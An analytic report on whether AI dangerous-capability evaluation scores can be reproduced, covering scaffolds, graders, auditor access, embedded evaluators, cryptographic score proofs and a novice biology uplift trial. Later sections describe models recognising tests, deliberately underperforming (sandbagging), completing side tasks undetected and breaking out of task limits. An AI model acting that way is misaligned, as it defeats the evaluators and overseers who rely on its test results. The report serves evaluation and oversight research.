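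Hardy and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce published research from its code. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability was much higher for ranking complete systems of model and scaffold (0.935 to 0.994) than for ranking models alone (0.148 to 0.841). Absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which is a problem for capability thresholds because they depend on absolute scores.

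OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes an ARC Prize figure of 70.3% on the standard setup. The model would cross an 80% threshold only on the adapted setup.

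ARC Prize had explained the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested the previous model, which scored 62.7% on one and 99.9% on the other. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare all models through the same interface, and the adapted one to measure how well a model performs with its own developer's features.

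OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official setup. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has a good case for ranking models, but the higher score matters more for a safety obligation because people who misuse a model can choose whichever setup works best.

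The scaffold can also change how dangerously a model behaves during a test. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes preliminary OpenAI experiments on whether models break into systems outside the limits of their task. It reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaces its research setup with the scaffold and instructions it uses in its products.

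### Effort, tools and time

Better elicitation can nearly double a score without any change to the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four benchmarks about what people believe and want. The builders could practise on a sample equal to 5% of the questions, and the researchers tested the finished scaffolds on a much larger hidden set. The best scaffold raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.91. Builders that reasoned for longer produced better scaffolds, so the result depended on the testers' effort as well as the model.

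It is debatable how much of that 0.91 reflects GPT-5.4-mini's own ability. Many of the gains came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary computer code, and on one benchmark the best scaffolds had found rules that gave the answers. A scaffold like that might be useless on a real task. But a scaffold that improves a model's performance across many tasks shows some of what a determined user could achieve, so a low score from a team that made little effort is weak evidence that a model is safe.

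Scores also depend on how much computation a model is allowed to use. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some coding agents adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct.

A limit can even make a good score impossible. In one data-cleaning task, Zhang and colleagues' models had to submit 750 rows at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens. The testers allowed some models 6,000 tokens and others 12,000, so a flawless model could have scored no more than about 0.26 or 0.46 out of 1, respectively. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded the task from their main results. But in the redshift task in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a larger budget lowered the score in one condition, possibly because the model spent the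 extra time on an approach that wasn't working.

Access to tools and the internet can inflate a score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran a software benchmark after blocking most network access and hiding each project's later history, where a model might find the original fix. This changed the score by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 Max. Two teams with different network rules could therefore get nearly the same score for one model but scores several points apart for another.

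### The grader

Graders can score work too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues examined one of their earlier benchmarks, in which models collect and clean trade data. Its original grader checked the format of a submission and the model's account of its work, but didn't compare the data with the right answer. It gave the same score, 0.987, to a correct set of records and an invented one.

The original scaffold made matters worse by doing all the difficult steps itself, so seven models submitted identical files and all scored 0.987. A second team could have reproduced that score exactly and learned nothing about the models. When the researchers left the difficult steps to the models and compared the answers with the true data, GPT-5 scored 1.000 and GPT-4o scored 0.400. The original grader would have given them 0.768 and 0.614, respectively.

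Some graders are better. The one for τ-bench correctly failed answers that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately corrupted. But other benchmarks have problems too. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) cites an audit which found that faults in tasks or grading can shift measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

### Changes behind the interface

Outsiders usually reach a model through an online interface, and the company can change the model or the software that runs it without changing the model's name. A second team that gets a different score therefore can't easily tell whether the company changed something or its own test setup differed from the first team's. How much these changes affect scores is unknown.

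A score can change because the developer updated the model between tests. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in September 2026, and a version dated October 17 at 78.1%. If DeepSeek had made the same update without a new label, a team that reran the September test afterward would have scored the model about 5 points higher without knowing why.

Some developers offer dated versions that stay fixed, but not for every model. Starace could not pin the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to a particular date. Running the old and new setups side by side partly solves this problem. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) did this for scaffolds that models had revised themselves. Because the model could have changed since the August tests, the study reran both the original and the revised scaffold instead of comparing new scores with old ones. The revised scaffold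 that had seemed better earlier beat the original again in all three new comparisons, by an average of 31 points. With only 20 games, the interval around that average ran from 10 to 52 points.

### When a rerun counts as a reproduction

A claim that somebody has reproduced a score means little until both teams know what was supposed to stay the same. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that developers should disclose the scaffold with every score, and gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. The scaffold is only part of what a second team needs. The first team has to fix the following and publish them, or at least give them to the checker in confidence:

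- the exact model version, its temperature and reasoning effort, and the instructions it received;
- the tasks, the scaffold's code, and the rules for tools and network access;
- the limits on tokens, time, processors and memory;
- the number of attempts at each task and the way they combine into a score;
- the grader's code and the rule for crashes and refusals;
- the result of every attempt at every task, without which nobody can make the task-by-task comparison;
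- the amount of work that went into elicitation, including any practice on similar tasks.

Software can keep much of this record automatically. *AgentCompass* (2026) describes a system that stores the exact configuration and a log for each task. It separates settings that change a model's behaviour from those that affect only how the test runs, such as the number of tasks in progress at once. This distinction is useful but imperfect, because running many tasks at once can slow the computer enough to make a model run out of time. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, has recalibrated limits on time, processors and memory, as well as repairs to some tasks. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

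The teams also need to agree in advance on how close their scores must be for a result to count as reproduced. Suppose the hacking test is as noisy, task for task, as SWE-Bench-Verified. The score from a single run of 100 tasks would then have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If each team averages ten runs of the same tasks with the same setup, their averages should be within about 3 points of each other 95% of the time. The teams could therefore set the limit at 3 points and treat a larger gap as a reason to look for a difference between their setups.

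A company or regulator could define a threshold in the same way, as an average of 65 on these 100 tasks with this setup. Ten runs that averaged 60 would have a margin of error of about 2 points, so the model would clearly be below the threshold. If the threshold instead refers to hacking tasks in general, the choice of tasks again adds uncertainty, and the testers need more tasks. The narrower definition is easier to check, but it doesn't establish whether those 100 tasks are a good guide to danger.

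A strict definition also creates a problem if the second team finds a better scaffold and scores 75. Under that definition, the second team ran a different test, and the company's 60 still stands as a reproducible score. But the model has now solved 75 of the tasks, so a threshold meant to detect dangerous abilities should apply to the higher score, unless the new scaffold supplied the answers.

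## What can an auditor, a regulator or a rival laboratory rerun?

A second team can rerun a test only if it has the model, the tasks and a way to grade the answers. An auditor can get all three for most tests that run entirely on computers, if the company agrees. A government laboratory can also build tests that few auditors could afford. A rival can rerun public tests on a competitor's released model, but little else unless the competitor cooperates or publishes the model itself.

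### What each kind of test requires

Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model on their own computers, examine its internal workings and retrain it. Most outsiders can use the model only through an interface. An interface is enough for most capability tests, but the public version of a model usually refuses dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. A hacking test on that version therefore measures the safeguards as much as the model's hacking ability. To measure that ability alone, testers need the filters switched off, and ideally a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to answer any request. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company let outside testers in cybersecurity and biology try its models both with and without safeguards.

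Public question sets are the easiest to rerun. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a simple program can grade the answers. Anyone can download the questions, so they could end up in a model's training data.

Private question sets avoid that problem but are harder for outsiders to get. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 included the Virology Capabilities Test, which other teams can use only with permission from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. A team that reruns the test also has to send every question to the developer's servers. OpenAI promises some testers that it won't retain their data, but they have to trust it to keep that promise. A laboratory running its own secret test on a competitor's model would have to trust that competitor in the same way.

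For agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, the second team also needs the first team's scaffold and settings. A company can give these to an auditor under contract, but a rival usually has to build its own setup, and that difference alone can move a score by tens of points. Rerunning a test on a simulated company network takes all of this plus security engineers and months of construction. The owners of these networks have good reason not to share them, because a developer with a copy could train on it.

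In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge its answers. OpenAI uses "red teaming" only for attacks on safeguards and calls tests of the underlying ability "probing". For GPT-5, it gave biologists a helpful-only model and let them invent their own scenarios. The biologists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. A second panel would invent different scenarios and might score the same answer differently, so its result would be more a second opinion than a rerun.

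Human trials in laboratories are the hardest to repeat. If 10% of novices complete a harmless version of a biological task without the model and 20% complete it with the model, a trial needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company might replace the model before a second team has recruited 400 volunteers, booked laboratories and obtained ethical approval.

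| Kind of test | What a rerun needs | Auditor | Regulator or government laboratory | Rival laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public question set | Interface; ideally safeguards off; little money | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the released version |
| Private question set | Questions and answers from their owner; protection against leaks | If the owner agrees | If the owner agrees, or with its own set | Rarely, because the owner may be a competitor |
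| Agent tasks | Scaffold, tools and computing budget; safeguards off | Yes, under contract | Yes, with the developer's help or legal powers | Roughly, with its own setup and safeguards on |
| Simulated network | The network; security engineers; safeguards off | Only if the owner shares it | Yes, if it has built one | Not without cooperation |
| Expert red-teaming | A new panel of specialists; safeguards off | A second opinion | A second opinion, possibly with classified knowledge | A second opinion on the released version |
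| Human trial | Hundreds of volunteers, laboratories and months of work | Rarely, because of cost | In principle | In principle, on the released version |

Some tests are too demanding for an auditor to rerun, even with full permission. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could do. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, because few organizations outside the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure. The reviewers spent several weeks on the evidence but didn't reproduce the result, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their review. A rival laboratory could have repeated the work once the weights were public, since it has the computers and staff.

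### A government-run network test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports an outside test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than the institute's earlier, weakly defended network, The Last Ones, and no planted way in, so a model has to find a route that the designers didn't know about.

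Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the institute's tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute noted that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that.

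Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78% on this network. They are weaker evidence about networks in general, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. The simulation also lacked cloud systems, real users and a security team watching for intruders.

The institute also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The result therefore shows that the models could move through the network and compromise it from inside, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately. Nobody could have spotted the setup error from the score alone, and a second team that copied the configuration exactly would have reproduced both the error and the score.

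The runs were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, so 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000. But the network took five months to design, build and secure. A checker would need a similar network and a model with its safeguards off, and spending more on tokens can't replace either.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in November, and the institute says its results support that rating. Because the institute ran a new test of the same ability, its results are stronger evidence than a rerun of OpenAI's own tests would have been. But in this case the company and the government agreed that the model was dangerous. It is harder to verify a company's claim that its model falls below a threshold, because a model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence than a success. The caveat about GPT-5.6 Sol shows this, and the institute describes its own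 results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets her see. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels, each with its own access, methods and cost.

At level 1, a small team tests one system for a few weeks or months. It works through an interface, can switch off the safeguards and runs its own private tests. It can find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, but may miss those that need skilled elicitation. It takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

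Auditors can begin to reproduce the company's own scores at level 2. They spend months examining samples of the training and test logs and rerunning some of the internal evaluations to confirm that the company conducted them as it described. They can catch a company that reported only its most favourable results. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use, because a company can change a filter or add a tool after the audit without changing the weights. The cost rises to $1 million or more, and a company determined to deceive the auditors could still succeed, for example by hiding a training run from them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become practical by the middle of the year.

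Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Level 3 would give several auditors access to all models, including their weights, for years at a time, and authority to examine any decision. It might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon. Level 4, which might follow late that year, assumes that the company is actively trying to deceive its auditors. It would involve unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records across the company's computers and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. They compared it to verifying an arms control treaty. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

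Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Money is less of a problem for METR than for most evaluators, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic likens them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

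The first results show the value and the limits of this access. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Doubling the speed of AI progress is part of its threshold for automated research, so a small difference mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

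METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report contained no figures from which a reader could reach that conclusion.

Readers still can't check most of METR's own reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November publications, not just the narrow categories announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.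 So the public has METR's judgement and a fairly good idea of what is missing, and a rival laboratory has little more.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR bases its judgement of a speed-up on confidential evidence that can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a second evaluator with the same laptops could reach a different conclusion.

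### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's terms used to be much stricter. Contract extracts it published in November 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated all outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A year later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups that may publish under their own control, subject to redactions.

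Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the largest stated team. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether tests would reveal it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual condition that bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

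METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and will share its findings mainly with them.

The fourth group, the nonprofit Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

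- It gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning.
- It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI approves the individual staff and can request redactions, but pays Transluce nothing.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version.

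The ban on publishing results about internal-only models affects outsiders most. A laboratory can use its most capable model internally for months before release, or never release it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Under the pilot's terms, Transluce could find a similar problem in an internal model and tell the board but not the public.

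OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The pilot still improves on the 2025 contracts. But all four assessments focus on how models behave and whether safeguards and monitoring work, so none commits anyone to rerunning the dangerous capability evaluations that trigger OpenAI's obligations.

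### Testing a competitor's model

Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2025 that rivals can test each other's models if both are willing. Each ran its own alignment tests on the other's released models through an interface, without receiving the weights, after the other had relaxed some external safeguards. Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to compare notes because such tests involve too many design choices for any single team to explore.

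The exercise was useful partly because each company brought scenarios that the other hadn't designed. For the same reason, neither reproduced the other's published scores. The tests also measured how models behave in difficult situations, such as whether they cooperate with misuse, rather than the most dangerous things they can do. A company could agree to such an exchange for last year's model but refuse it for the model it is about to release, which is the one its rivals worry about.

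Outsiders can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 with no company involvement. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own evaluation of DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. The developer can't change downloaded weights between two tests, which removes one common source of disagreement. A tester can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as a criminal could.

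A government laboratory could give rival laboratories a common measure of closed models without requiring them to trust one another. The British institute plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. If it tested each model on the same network, with the same number of attempts and the same limits, and published the results, each laboratory could compare itself with its competitors without seeing their models. The laboratories would have to trust the institute's setup, including its ability to find its own mistakes.

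### Proving a score without revealing the model or the questions

Suppose a company won't share its weights and an examiner won't share her questions. Secure hardware offers a way to run the test anyway. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The procedure works like this:

1. The company computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single number. The examiner does the same for her questions and answers, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can confirm a guess. Both publish their fingerprints, so neither can switch files later.
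2. They agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, grades the answers and releases only the score. Both read the code to make sure it leaks nothing else.
3. The enclave loads the program. The chip then signs a statement of exactly which program is running, with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This is called attestation.
4. Each side checks the statement and sends its files in encrypted form. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
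5. The program checks that the files match the published fingerprints and runs the test. It then issues a signed record of the fingerprints, the settings and the score.
6. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. A rival can confirm that the model with this fingerprint scored 60 on the questions with that one, though it has seen neither.

Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK institute on Nvidia H100 chips. It has so far worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

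A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify a score mathematically, without trusting the chip or learning the model's weights. The company runs the model on its own computers and produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to the committed questions, gave the stated score. The company has to see the questions to run them, so this method hides them from the public and rivals but not from the company itself. Hiding the weights from the checker and the questions from the company at the same time requires additional techniques that are even slower.

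The proofs take a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Such systems also convert a model's weights to whole numbers, so the model in the proof differs slightly from the one customers use. Secure hardware is more realistic for an agent test with thousands of steps.

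Both methods leave gaps. The record identifies the model only by its fingerprint, so someone must check separately that the company deploys the same model. A company could also run the test ten times and publish only the lowest score. If a single run of 100 hacking tasks varies by about 3.4 points, as estimated earlier, the lowest of ten would on average be about 5 points below the true mean. The proof for that run would still be valid. A public log of every attempt would prevent this, provided the company couldn't run the test elsewhere.

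The proof would be equally valid if the scaffold was poor, if the questions had leaked into the training data, or if the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). It also covers only the computation, so a chip can't be used to verify that a panel of virologists judged an answer well or that 400 volunteers followed the instructions in a laboratory.

### Reporting templates

Many checkers will have only the company's published report, with no access through an enclave or at its offices. STREAM, a technical standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, specifies what such a report should contain, initially for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The developer should explain which threat a test addresses, how its questions and grading work, how the testers elicited the model's best performance, how the model and human experts scored, and how the results affected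 the developer's conclusions. Companies can enter these details in a three-page template, where readers can see which ones are missing.

A completed template would give a second team much of the information it needs for a rerun and help a regulator choose which results to retest. It would not supply the model, a version of it without safeguards, or the secret questions, and a reader can't tell from the form whether its entries are true.

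Another technical standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to report on its pilot at OpenAI. The two standards complement each other, because even a well-documented score is weaker evidence if the developer controlled which models the evaluator could see.

Better reporting also needs to come with clearer thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. With commitments worded like that, a regulator could reproduce a company's capability evaluation score exactly and still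 be unable to tell whether the company had broken them.

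## What does a reproduced score leave unproved?

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles, as Yacobucci (2015) reported in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. A second laboratory repeating the official test would have got the same clean result.

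Agreement between testers therefore doesn't establish validity, a distinction that *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies to AI agents. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The invented company's score of 60 out of 100 could be good evidence that its model can find flaws in small programs but poor evidence that the model couldn't break into a well-defended bank.

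Messick named two main ways the interpretation of a test score can fail. The test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as a hacking test without defenders does. The score can also depend on something other than that ability, such as familiarity with the test's format.

### What a failed test can mean

Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't do a task, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. If a model fails the same task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

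That calculation assumes the testers elicited the model's best performance, but a poor scaffold or too little elicitation can lower a score by tens of points. Refusals lower scores too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its September 2026 model with looser safeguards for vetted users, reports that the company addressed this problem by running several biology tests on an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

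### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. It is hard to establish how often, because the measured rate depends on the researchers' prompts and on which model wrote the ordinary conversations used for comparison.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI trained models not to misbehave covertly, the models did it less often but also became more aware of their situation, so part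 of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

Most of this research concerns how models behave rather than how capable they are, but a capability score has the same weakness if a model deliberately underperforms on the test. Researchers have shown that models can underperform selectively when instructed to, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that rules based on test scores could then systematically underestimate what models can do.

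Psychologists can catch people who fake memory loss by giving them a multiple-choice test. With four choices per question, someone who knows nothing should get about 25% right, so a person who scores far below that must know the answers and be avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* tested this method on small language models told to do badly, and the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the method would miss them.

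Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. The company also reports that the model was among the best it had tested at completing side tasks undetected. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Rerunning an evaluation doesn't help detect sandbagging, because a model that underperforms on purpose for one team would probably do the same for the next.

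### Practice and saturation

Training on similar tasks, by contrast, inflates scores. If the invented company trained its model on thousands of exercises in the same format as the 100 hacking tasks, the score might rise from 60 to 80 even if the model got no better at attacking real networks. For a safety trigger, this error is less dangerous because it brings safeguards in too early rather than too late. But it would mislead a rival trying to work out who is ahead, and a company could also use it to dismiss any high score it finds inconvenient.

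A test also becomes less useful as models get better at it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that models have reached in practice. When scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the study calls it stagnation. It examined 60 widely used benchmarks, and 29 had high or very high saturation, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

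Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test may have stagnated. Anthropic's last three models in the Mythos 5.1 report scored between 0.55 and 0.59 out of 1. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, the ranking of two of them reversed.

A saturated test can still show that a model is above a threshold, but not how far above. Anthropic didn't run its automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of the model scored within the threshold range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. As tests saturate, developers rely more on judgement, which outsiders can't check by rerunning a test.

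### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By the summer of 2025, models had already outscored experts on written biology questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that summer, which tested whether models could help beginners in a laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

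The participants worked with a harmless virus and had no instructors or written protocols. Their five tasks together imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is weak evidence on whether models help or hinder. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

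The secondary outcomes slightly favour the models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, that difference was statistically significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

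Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the 6.6% they saw.

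The trial's results still differ greatly from the models' test scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests may overestimate the help a novice gets, because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants may also have been poor at getting good answers from the models, and the trial can't separate that explanation from the others.

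The trial used models that are now more than a year old, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 arriving in the trial's last few weeks. The results therefore can't rule out a large effect from the models of December 2026, or from today's more experienced users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Participants also received the equipment and materials and worked on separate tasks, so the trial didn't test whether anyone could complete a whole project alone.

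The trial is still good evidence that a model can beat experts on a written test without making novices much more successful in a laboratory. Later trials can also use the internet group's results as a baseline, since those results don't depend on which models are current. But a developer that wants to claim low uplift for a new model needs a new trial.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

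Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic also sets a score for each automated test above which it considers the result notable, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded that score on most of the tests.

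| Test | Mark for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks (CB-1) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (CB-1) | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders (CB-1) | All criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All criteria for 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences (CB-2) | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Passed in both parts |
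| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (CB-2) | Score of a specialized protein model | Passed |

Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross CB-1, and treated it as if it did. It decided that the model did not cross CB-2, even though it had passed the marks on both relevant tests. The company considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, so it relied heavily on experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They found that the model made overoptimistic plans, rarely had original ideas and sometimes misrepresented published findings.

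The experts also rated how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

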